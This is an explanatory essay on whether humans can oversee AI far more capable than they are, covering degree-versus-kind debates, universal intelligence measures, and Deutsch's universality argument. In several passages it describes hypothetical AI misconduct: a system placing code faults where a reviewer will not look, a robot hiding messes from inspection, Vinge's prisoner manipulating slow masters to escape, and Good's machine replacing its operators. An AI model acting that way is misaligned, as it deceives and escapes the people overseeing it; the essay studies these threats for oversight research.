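# Human oversight of AI across a large intelligence gap, and whether that gap is one of degree or of kind

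## What is the disagreement about?

Human oversight of AI means that people watch and judge what an AI system does, and can correct or stop it. This arrangement is familiar when people understand the work at least as well as the system does. It is less clear what happens to oversight when the system is more capable than they are. Some writers, including the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argue that people could not meaningfully control an AI far more intelligent than they are. Others hold that all finite minds, human or artificial, lie on one scale, and that people can therefore bridge any gap with enough time, tools and good procedures.

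A payroll manager at a hospital asks an AI system to rewrite the software that pays 6,000 staff. By the afternoon she has 20,000 lines of new code, a set of tests that all pass, and a clear explanation of the design. She is a competent programmer, but the system is better. At a careful 200 lines an hour, she would need 100 hours to read everything, and payday is on Friday. She has to approve the work or refuse it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act on their own, mentions that supervision is strained in both of her circumstances, when an agent works faster than a person can review and when it works outside the reviewer's expertise. More time would solve the problem of speed. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether more time could also make up for the missing expertise.

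### The terms

*Effective oversight* is oversight that in fact detects and corrects serious errors or misconduct. A head chef who tastes every dish before it leaves the kitchen, and can send it back, exercises oversight, but if she has a heavy cold she may catch nothing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines effective oversight by four conditions, all of which must hold. The overseer needs causal power (a dish the chef rejects does go back), epistemic access (she can taste it and knows how it ought to taste), self-control, and fitting intentions (she cares more about the food than about finishing early). Self-control involves more than staying alert. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that an overseer under threat has also lost it, because somebody else now steers her actions.

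The payroll manager has causal power, since she can refuse to install the code, and the case gives no reason to doubt her self-control or intentions. Her problem is epistemic access. How much she needs depends on the setting, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* acknowledges that the definition stays vague because the same checks can be effective in one context and not in another. With 6,000 salaries at stake, she needs more than the quick look that would be enough for the canteen menu.

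*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer supervise an AI system that outperforms it on the task. Similarly, a father who can no longer solve a quadratic equation can still check his daughter's solution by putting her number back into the equation.

The *intelligence gap* is the difference in general problem-solving ability between an AI and the humans overseeing it. When researchers measure only performance on tasks, "capability gap" is the better term. A club chess player who loses every game to a grandmaster faces a capability gap, but may well be better at other things, such as practicing law. The difference between an adult and a six-year-old is closer to an intelligence gap, because the adult does better on almost any problem.

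A *superintelligence* greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but doesn't qualify, because it does nothing else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word common, distinguished three forms: a mind may be faster than ours, may consist of many minds working together, or may think better thoughts. He believed any of them could in time develop the technology for the others. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) questioned this. He replied that processing speed has grown enormously without by itself improving the quality of AI, which he thought came from better theories and algorithms and from greater capacity.

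Their exchange touches on the distinction between degree and kind. In a *difference in degree*, both sides have an ability but one has more of it, and the other could in principle make up the shortfall with time, memory or tools. For example, a slow reader can finish the same novel as a fast reader by taking longer. In a *difference in kind*, one side has an ability that the other lacks and could not gain with any amount of time or tools. For example, a dog could never follow the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

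The definition of degree depends heavily on the phrase "in principle". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) examines a training method in which people rate a model's outputs. It classes bad ratings caused by limited time, attention or care as tractable, and those caused by poor judgment of hard examples, which can persist even with perfect information and extended time, as fundamental. But the fundamental group also includes cases where raters could find what they need through extensive research that nobody can realistically do. So overseers may never close a gap in practice, even if it is one of degree.

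### From Turing to scalable oversight

On 15 May 1951 Alan Turing gave a talk about thinking machines on the BBC's Third Programme. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, follows the argument from the surviving transcript. Turing said that a digital computer is universal, in the sense that with the right program it can replace any rival design of calculating machine. If brains are also a sort of machine, then a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He added a point directly relevant to oversight, that a computer does only what we order it to do, but we do not necessarily know what the consequences of our orders will be. A week earlier in the same series, the mathematician Max Newman had noted that even a program of moderate length can become so complex in operation that its author cannot predict its course.

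In a passage that Wilks quotes, Turing also asked where people would stand if a machine thought more intelligently than they do. He expected that humans as a species would feel greatly humbled even if they kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. The statistician I. J. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and these could do the same again, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to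 keep it under control" (full passage in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*). In this account, people would learn how to oversee the machine from the machine itself.

Five years later, Good returned to the idea of cutting the power and thought it would not be so simple (excerpted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The machine could recommend who its operators should be, recommend good pay for them, and later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians.

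Machine learning researchers took a more practical approach to the problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set superintelligence aside and wrote about a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its designers would train it on how happy the user would be after carefully inspecting the result for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so the designers use quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether the floor has visible dirt. These signals miss some mistakes. For example, the robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone, and it can only occasionally ask the staff whether they have lost anything.

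Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of scalable oversight, and treated human attention as limited. One of their proposals was to let the robot see its true reward in only a small fraction of its attempts (10% in a suggested first experiment) while the researchers still score it on all of them. The robot then has to learn which easily observed signals predict the careful human verdict, and under what conditions. Throughout, they assume that the careful verdict is a good one, and that a user who spends hours inspecting the office can tell whether it is clean.

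That assumption is missing from the definition now in common use. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe scalable oversight as the supervision of systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a given task requires. They want supervision to stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, and they ran a first test in which people questioned an error-prone chat assistant. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise refers to models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. *AI Alignment* (2023) keeps both senses of the term, listing the cost of frequent human evaluation alongside the complexity of the behavior that people have to evaluate. The term therefore covers supervisors who lack time as well as those who lack ability, and a method that saves time may not make up for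 a lack of ability.

### Two questions and four positions

People disagree about whether the intelligence gap is one of degree or of kind, and about how a gap of a given size affects oversight. The answer to the first question doesn't settle the second. Whether the gap is one of degree or of kind, there is some case for being hopeful about oversight and some case for despairing of it.

People who think the gap is one of degree, and that oversight is possible, can start from Turing's universal machine. If the brain belongs to the same broad class of machines as the computer, then a person with pencil, paper and unlimited patience can work through any program one step at a time, limited only by time and memory. Oversight is then a problem of using a limited budget well, much as Amodei and colleagues described it, although they took no position on the nature of intelligence.

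People who see the gap as one of degree can still doubt that oversight would work. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Vinge had little doubt that within some years of such thinking the prisoner would find "helpful advice" for the masters that would incidentally set him free. The difference in speed is clearly one of degree. Turing, who put brains and computers in the same class, also expected machines to take control at some stage.

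Vinge's essay also contains a comparison that suggests a difference in kind, though he does not speak of degree and kind here. In the text given in The Decoder's *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. A rabbit would not become able to supervise its owner even after studying him for a century, so a reader who takes the comparison literally will conclude that the gap is one of kind and that oversight across it is hopeless.

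The remaining combination, a difference in kind with oversight still possible, sounds the least natural. An example is a woman who cannot tell red from green and has two balls that look identical to her. A friend claims that they differ in color. She puts the balls behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A friend who was only guessing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, she has excellent grounds to believe that the balls differ, though she still cannot see the difference. This is only a stand-in for a true difference in kind, because an instrument could measure the color for her, but the test does not use one. If people could check an AI's important claims in a similar way, they might be able to oversee work that they could never understand.

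Some arguments about control do not depend on whether the gap is one of degree or of kind. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes the worry that people will hand most decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better, and will thereby lose control of the future. According to the page, the argument may work whether AI systems think better, more cheaply or faster than people. The main counterargument listed there does not depend on the distinction either: people already own software that is far superior to them, and owning it does not generally seem to disempower them.

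### Who oversees, and what they are up against

The size of the gap also depends on who is on the human side of it. AI Impacts quotes a story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it. He has no adult allies, but he can use interviews, work trials and references to judge the many candidates. He is the *unaided person*, and he faces the whole gap between a child and a capable executive.

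A *person with tools and AI assistants* faces a smaller gap, provided that the help is sound. Suppose the boy has a calculator, a law library and an adviser. He has to choose the adviser too, and he is no better at judging advisers than at judging executives. Bowman and colleagues expect future overseers to be in about this position, with many tools, including a capable AI system that they cannot fully trust, but no straightforward way to be certain that any particular decision is right.

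An *institution* is another kind of overseer. A court could appoint trustees for the boy, and the trustees could hire auditors, demand the accounts and dismiss the manager. In AI, this kind of oversight includes proposed audits of systems throughout their development and deployment, which *What Is AI Safety?* counts among the efforts to fit AI into larger social systems. Institutions can divide labor. If the hospital gives the payroll manager four equally skilled colleagues, they can split her 100 hours of reading into 20 hours each. But if all five would miss the same subtle error, splitting the work won't help them catch it. Institutions also tend to be slow, and they may come to depend on AI for their own work. A claim that "humans" can or cannot oversee a system is incomplete unless it specifies which of these overseers it concerns.

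It matters just as much whether the overseen system is only better at the task or is also trying to mislead its overseers. Bowman and colleagues distinguish models that have knowledge or capabilities we lack from models that are "acting intentionally to mislead us". Their example of the first kind is a model that gives medical advice. It has read far more research than any clinician, but also a great deal that is outdated or debunked, so it can give wrong answers without intending to mislead.

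Suppose ten of the payroll manager's 20,000 lines of code are faulty and she has time to read 2,000. If the faults are scattered at random, she has about a 65% chance of reading at least one. If the system can predict which lines she will read and puts the faults elsewhere, she has no chance. She could restore the 65% chance by choosing lines at random, which the system couldn't predict. But she would still have to recognize a fault, and a deceptive system will have made its faults look like good code.

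Likewise, in Cotra's story, an honest candidate and one who only seems honest may do equally well in the interview. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) predicts that people will eventually be unable to tell whether a very intelligent AI is acting in their interest or deceiving them.

Some cases fall in between. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that might learn to cover a mess with something it cannot see through, because it is rewarded when no mess is visible. The robot need not intend to deceive anyone, but a person who glances around the room gets the same false impression that a liar would have given her.

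## Can the intelligence of humans and AI be measured on one scale?

If every intelligence gap is one of degree, it should be possible to place any two minds on one scale. IQ tests provide such a scale for people, but they are little help in comparing a person with a chess program or a dolphin. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) proposed a measure that applies to any agent. They condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and turned it into a formula.

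### A scale with an ideal agent at the top

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent acts, and its environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money is the reward. An agent's score is

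Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score, or "universal intelligence".
- μ is a single environment. E contains every environment whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string has a high one, because no program much shorter than the string will do.
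- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of program halves it.

Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They noted that IQ tests also rely on this principle. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next, but an examiner would mark 58 as wrong.

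The score works like an average over environments drawn at random, with simple ones drawn more often. Hutter had earlier defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that maximizes this average, so no agent can score higher. At every step, AIXI considers all the environments that fit its experience so far, weights them by simplicity, works through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI exists only in theory because no computer can calculate K in general.

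Other agents score lower. An agent that acts at random is near the bottom. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward does better, and one that also plans two steps ahead does better still. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, below even the table-based program, because chess is only one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. They thought that the human brain, which largely serves the human senses, might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

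All these scores lie strictly between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no agent can score 1, because one environment never gives any reward, and none can score 0, because another always gives the maximum reward. Every agent is therefore a finite distance from every other agent and from the ideal.

Leike and Hutter also proved that agents which run on an ordinary computer can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. In the proof, the agent stores a table of what AIXI would do in the first k steps and looks up each action. In their version of the measure, later rewards count for less. If each step counts 5% less than the one before, the first 90 steps carry 99% of the value, so an agent that copies AIXI for 90 steps loses at most 0.01. This fits the definition of a difference in degree very well, because memory alone closes almost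 all of the gap. But even if the environment had only two possible responses at each step, the table would need about 10^27 entries. There is also no general method for filling it in, because AIXI's choices are not computable.

The idea of a single scale still has support. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, describes machine intelligence as a continuum with AIXI's theory, "Universal AI", as its endpoint. It places superintelligence at the point on this continuum where a system is more capable than large organizations of people.

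### The choice of weights

Suppose that there are only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. (Real ones would be far longer.)

| Environment | Weight | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Third | 1/8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.0625 = 0.7125. Agent B scores 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.625, so A is more intelligent. If we reverse the weights, so that the first environment counts for 1/8 and the third for 1/2, B leads by 0.775 to 0.5625, although neither agent has changed.

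The weights can change in this way because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter calculate K for a *reference machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many to choose from. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe on one machine may take 1 bit on another. Any of these machines can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to K. That difference is harmless for many purposes, but in this formula K is an exponent. The reversal in the example moves two of the environments by only two bits each, which changes their weights by a factor of four, and a difference of ten bits would change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

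Leike and Hutter showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They took AIXI, built for one reference machine, and constructed an environment in which its first action leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0, and any other first action leads to "heaven", where it is always 1. If a second reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01 on that machine, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. They also proved that for every computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. They concluded that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is "entirely subjective".

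It is hard to say what would make a machine natural, which weakens the objection that these machines are contrived, though Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. A short translation program is not enough. Some of their machines need only about ten extra bits to run all the original machine's programs, yet they punish every departure from a fixed routine so severely that AIXI sticks to the routine unless it expects to earn less than, say, 0.001. Requiring short translations in both directions does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to choose the first machine. Markus Müller tried to derive a natural machine from how easily all machines simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution.

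So the claim that all gaps are gaps in degree is only partly right. Once someone has chosen a machine, every agent has a finite score. But how far people score below a given AI, and even which of them scores higher, depends on the machine. Legg and Hutter had seen this problem. They expected the choice among *simple* machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. The contrived machines do not refute this, but Legg and Hutter did not prove it. Some critics also see no reason to favor simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting those environments.

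Samuel Allen Alexander, a researcher at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, tried to do without weights in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). His method compares two agents by an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more in it, as *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. In the example above, the first environment votes for A, the third votes for B, and the second is tied. A voting rule then determines which groups of environments prevail. Alexander takes his rules from mathematical logic, but the choice among them is still arbitrary, as the choice of weights was. With finitely many voters, a rule of this type always makes one environment a dictator. With infinitely many, there are rules without a dictator, but logicians have proved that nobody can write one down.

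Building a test from the score is also not straightforward, because the score is computable only in the limit, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) deals with both difficulties by using a language model as the reference machine. This is still a choice, but the justification is that such a model has absorbed a great deal of human culture.

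In his test, the examinee continues a sequence such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The rule here is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". An item's difficulty is the number of bits the reference model needs to encode the rule given the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply the rule. The test excludes items with rival answers. For example, "a, b, b, c, c" could continue with another c (one a, two b's, three c's) or with d (one a, then every letter twice).

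The twelve language models tested did worse as the calculated difficulty rose (a correlation of −0.79), and their abilities largely agreed with an existing index of AI capabilities (0.76). The scale starts at zero and has no upper end, and each additional bit doubles the effort of a blind search for the rule. Hernández-Orallo could certify items over a range of about 190 bits beyond the strongest model. A solver that had to make up 190 bits by search alone would need about 10^57 times as many steps; the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. By the definition, this is a difference in degree, even though search alone could not close it in any practical amount of time. Only language models took the test, so the results do not show where people would fall on the scale.

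### Gaps that real numbers cannot express

All of these scores are real numbers, regardless of the weights, and any two real numbers are a finite distance apart. Choosing real numbers therefore guarantees a finite gap between any two minds, whatever those minds are like. Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that this choice may be a mistake.

Real numbers have the *Archimedean property*, which means that repeatedly adding a fixed positive amount will eventually exceed any given number. Imagine an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and one further agent that is significantly more intelligent than all of them. If "significantly" means a lead of at least some fixed amount, the scores in the series grow without limit, so one of them eventually passes the score of the agent that is supposed to be above them all. Alexander proved that no assignment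 of real numbers avoids this contradiction. If the scores only have to be in the right order, they can stay below the top agent's score, but then they get closer and closer together, and very large differences between very capable agents would look tiny.

Computer science has orders of this kind. One program's running time may grow in proportion to n, another's to n², a third's to n³, and so on, while yet another's grows like 2^n, which eventually exceeds all of them. Whether intelligence is ordered this way is an open question. Alexander lists it among his speculative examples and calls the idea plausible.

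If it is, mathematicians already have suitable numbers. The simplest system Alexander considers has an infinitely small number, ε, and the series ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on never reaches 1. An agent with a score of 1 would be infinitely above every agent in that series. He discusses such numbers mainly as rewards for training AI. A robot surgeon, for instance, should treat killing the patient as worse than every procedure in an endless series of ever worse ones. He finds the simplest system too limited for this and prefers a much larger one, the surreal numbers, though he hesitates to call it practical.

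Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, measures intelligence itself with *ordinals*, which continue counting after all the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, later ω + ω, and later still ω × ω. He imagines an agent that does nothing but prove theorems forever in an empty room, and asks how large an ordinal it can name with a computer program. A program that ends immediately stands for 0. A program that prints that program stands for 1, and one that prints this second program stands for 2. An agent could go on like this forever, but a cleverer one would notice the pattern and write a single program that prints all of these programs in turn, which stands for ω. A new pattern begins there, and getting beyond it takes another insight. Roughly, the agent's level is the limit of the ordinals that it can name and knows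 to be ordinals.

This makes the idea of a difference in kind precise. The agent has already had unlimited time, so more time cannot raise its level. But the definition of a difference in kind also mentions tools, and it is less clear whether tools could raise the level. Another agent could tell a real agent about a larger ordinal, but Alexander's agents observe nothing and receive no messages.

Alexander says that an agent "totally endorses" another if it knows a program that generates everything the other knows, and also knows that the other is truthful. He proved that the endorsing agent must have a strictly higher level. Among his ideal agents, then, an overseer can never totally endorse an equal or superior. He takes this as evidence against Good's intelligence explosion, since designers could not fully vouch for machines more intelligent than themselves. The theorem only concerns certainty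 about everything the other agent knows, so a weaker overseer might still be able to check single claims.

### One ability or many

Alexander concedes that his levels are a simplification, because one agent may be more intelligent than another in some ways and less intelligent in others. He compares them to IQ scores, which psychologists use despite the same problem. Some critics think this problem rules out any single scale.

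Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, ask how anyone would construct such a scale. One would have to list all the types of task, decide how much each counts, and combine the results. It is unclear, for example, whether recognizing objects in a cluttered room, which takes very complex processing, should be counted together with solving verbal puzzles. A system might get an intelligence level of 3.56 on "Model X", they write, but there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. This is the same problem as with the reference machine, except that here it arises without a contrived machine.

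Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman ability in some areas with surprising errors in others, and sometimes within the same area. If so, overseers cannot conclude from a foolish mistake that a system is weak overall, or from a brilliant answer that it is reliable elsewhere. Overseers used to judging people could easily make either error. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still call general intelligence a matter of degree, in a very large number of dimensions at once, and do not conclude that AI differs from people in kind.

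*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes two camps. *Realists* believe that there is one universal process of intelligence, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how well they approximate it. *Pluralists* deny all three. Oldenburg and colleagues class Legg and Hutter's formula as realist, because anyone who adds up rewards from different environments assumes that those rewards are comparable.

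Realists and pluralists disagree about how to interpret even an ant's navigation. A desert ant finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distances and directions it has traveled. This would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that remembers landmarks would do better. Realists say both animals approximately solve the same problem, planning a path. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is a description human observers impose, and that the two animals face different problems. Oldenburg and colleagues also raise an objection to pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. On a strict pluralist view, asking whether the gap between people and AI is one of degree or of kind makes sense only for particular abilities, not for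 intelligence overall.

Even a single test can conflate two qualities. Suppose one system solves every problem up to difficulty 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and nothing above it, while a second solves half of the problems at every difficulty. Their *capability*, measured by the total amount solved, is the same. Their *generality*, which is how completely a system covers the problems up to its limit, is very different. In tests of people, other animals and AI systems, some very specialized individuals were highly capable, and some general ones were not. The difference matters to an overseer because if the first system solves a problem of difficulty 5, she can trust it with all the easier ones, but if the second does, she learns almost nothing about whether it will solve the next problem, however easy.

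Even if agents have many separate abilities, one agent can still be better overall than another. The decathlon's points table is arbitrary, but an Olympic decathlete who beats a casual jogger in all ten events would win under any table. An agent that earned 0.95, 0.9 and 1.0 in the three environments above would similarly score higher than both A and B, as long as every environment had some weight. Bostrom also defines superintelligence domain by domain, so his definition needs no overall score.

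Another theorem by Leike and Hutter limits this reply. If all computable environments count, no agent is at least as good as another in every one of them and better in some. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards its choices and punishes all others. "Better overall" therefore always means better across some selection of environments. For oversight, the selection is often fairly clear. The payroll manager needs to know how the system compares with her at writing payroll software, and perhaps at hiding faults in it, but not how well it does in deserts and forests.

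### What an average leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on a scale, agents' average scores would not be enough to predict who wins a direct contest. The simple table-keeping program has a higher universal intelligence than Deep Blue, but it would lose to Deep Blue at chess every time. The size of the gap between two agents' scores also doesn't predict how often the higher scorer wins. A sprinter who is consistently 1% faster than his rival wins almost every race, but a careful ten-year-old can hold any opponent to a draw in tic-tac-toe, because she can learn to play perfectly and no amount of intelligence beats perfect play. Predicting contests requires a scale based on contests, such as the Elo ratings of chess players.

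It is just as hard to tell from two scores whether one agent could check the other's work. Two translators may be equally good overall, but if one works from Finnish and the other from Korean, neither can check the other's work. Conversely, in Hernández-Orallo's test, fairly small language models can verify the answers to items that are too hard for the strongest examinee. The examiner starts with the rule and can easily produce the sequence from it, while the examinee sees only the sequence and has to find the rule.

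## Could an AI have thoughts that no human could understand?

An overseer can often check an answer she could not have found herself. But some answers may be beyond her even when someone explains them, just as no explanation of prime numbers would help a dog. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, believes people face no such barrier. He calls people *universal explainers*, meaning that a person can come to understand anything that any mind can understand. If he is right, AI systems may think faster than people and remember more, but the gap will always be one of degree.

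### The argument from universality

Deutsch's model is the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. One machine might add numbers and another sort names. A *universal* Turing machine can read another machine's table from its own tape and do whatever that machine would do. A device with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether the brackets match in a formula of any length, because it eventually runs out of memory to count them. With an endless tape and a suitable table, it can check the brackets and run every program that any computer can run. A faster machine would finish sooner but could not compute anything new.

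In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. On hardware, Deutsch argued that a brain can run any program, so only its speed and memory limit what it can compute. If someone built a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people could use it to speed up their own thinking. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, he added that a universal machine can perform any computation that any physical object can perform, so no AI can have a wider range than a universal machine.

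An AI might still have a special component for some kind of insight that human brains lack. Deutsch answers by imagining a person born without the part of the brain that lets others feel love. That part exchanges electrical signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain, and an artificial device could work out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust. With the device, the person could feel love like anyone else. Deutsch thinks the same is true of mathematical insight.

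A computer that can run every program still needs the right one, so the argument can't rest on hardware alone. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch says that if Rees means our brains are too slow or too small, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that no such aid could ever help, he is claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch considers that an appeal to the supernatural, and says that if we accepted it, we would never have needed to give up myths such as that of Persephone.

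The last step does not follow, because something that no person can explain may still, without any miracle, have an explanation that another mind could grasp. Deutsch has a point that such claims are arbitrary, since nobody can say what the missing explanation is, but an arbitrary claim can still be true. The mathematics of Turing machines does not settle the matter, because it is about computing, not explaining. Deutsch himself calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and he only tentatively assumes that the abilities of a mind come together in a single jump.

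Patel questioned whether the theory holds even within our own species. He cited a literacy survey that put 21% to 24% of Americans at the lowest level, where people cannot do things like find the expiry date on a driver's license, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, apart from people with serious brain defects. He compared them to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, and to his own relatives, who quickly learned new languages after they had to emigrate. Deutsch may be right, but his answer makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can attribute any failure to learn to a lack of motivation or background.

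Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, defends a similar view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. Ruthenis regards general intelligence as binary, like the universality of a Turing machine, and emphasizes that people can work around their mental limits with abstraction as well as pen and paper. Nobody can keep track of every trader in a city, so people think about "the market", which follows rules of its own. Similarly, they treat a long series of chess moves as one strategy. Ruthenis argues that people can form abstractions from anything, including other abstractions, and concludes that they can comprehend any system and that their limits are only quantitative.

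Some people go further and argue that if no human could ever grasp a concept, probably no agent could. They think an average person is closer to the best possible superintelligence than to a honeybee.

Defenders of universality disagree about whether oversight will work. Ruthenis expects that an AI that crosses the threshold will soon outpace people, and that the methods used to supervise earlier systems will fail. Deutsch thinks such an AI would be a person, whom society should educate and include. He finds runaway improvement implausible because improving hardware requires experiments, which take time however fast the AI thinks.

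### Is a better mind more than a faster one?

Two of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, the faster mind (*speed superintelligence*) and the group of minds (*collective superintelligence*), are easy to reconcile with Deutsch's view. The mind that thinks better thoughts, which Bostrom calls a *quality superintelligence*, is harder to reconcile. It can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, though it need not be faster or better at the things people can do. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, compares the ways of being more intelligent to the ways of being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

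Bostrom says that the three forms of superintelligence differ in *direct reach*, the tasks they can do well themselves. They have the same *indirect reach*, the tasks they could eventually get done, because each could create the others. By this standard, crossing the English Channel is within the indirect reach of a woman who cannot swim, because she can build a boat. People who build a superintelligence might likewise extend their indirect reach to everything it can do, without understanding any of it.

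Adding up all the whole numbers from 1 to 10^15, at one addition a second, would take a person about 32 million years. Bostrom estimates that electronic components are ten million times faster than neurons, and a person who worked that much faster would need a little over three years. A schoolgirl could find the answer in about a minute by noticing that the first and last numbers have the same sum as the second and second-to-last, and so on inward. There are 5 × 10^14 such pairs, and each adds up to 10^15 + 1, so she only has to multiply.

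So a good idea can help more than an enormous advantage in speed. Speed can also lead to good ideas, since someone with three years of adding ahead of her would probably stop and look for a trick. That makes it hard to separate speed from quality. It is also hard to say how much better one mind is than another in quality. According to the reading group's guide, a person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but it is not obvious how to multiply quality by ten.

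The schoolgirl can teach the woman her trick in another minute, which closes this particular gap. A difference in quality would be a difference in kind only if some of the superior mind's ideas were impossible to teach.

### Computing without understanding

Many calculations have no known shortcut, and 10^15 steps are few by the standards of AI. A high-end AI chip performs about that many operations in a second. A language model that uses 500 billion parameters for each word or word fragment needs roughly 10^12 operations to produce one, so 10^15 operations produce about 1,000 of them, or a page and a half of text. A clerk doing the same arithmetic by hand, at one operation per second, would need 32 million years. She would be able to do every step and would end up with the text, but she still might not know why the model produced it.

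Commenters discussing Deutsch's book make the same objection with other examples. One writes that a person with endless time and an endless notebook could compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even small inputs give huge numbers, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result. In this commenter's view, understanding something means fitting it into a picture of the world, forming opinions about it and being able to transform it in sensible ways. Another commenter considers teaching a kindergartner to manipulate the symbols of logic. The child could carry out every operation without knowing why. If he forgot a rule, he could not work it out again and might not notice that it was missing.

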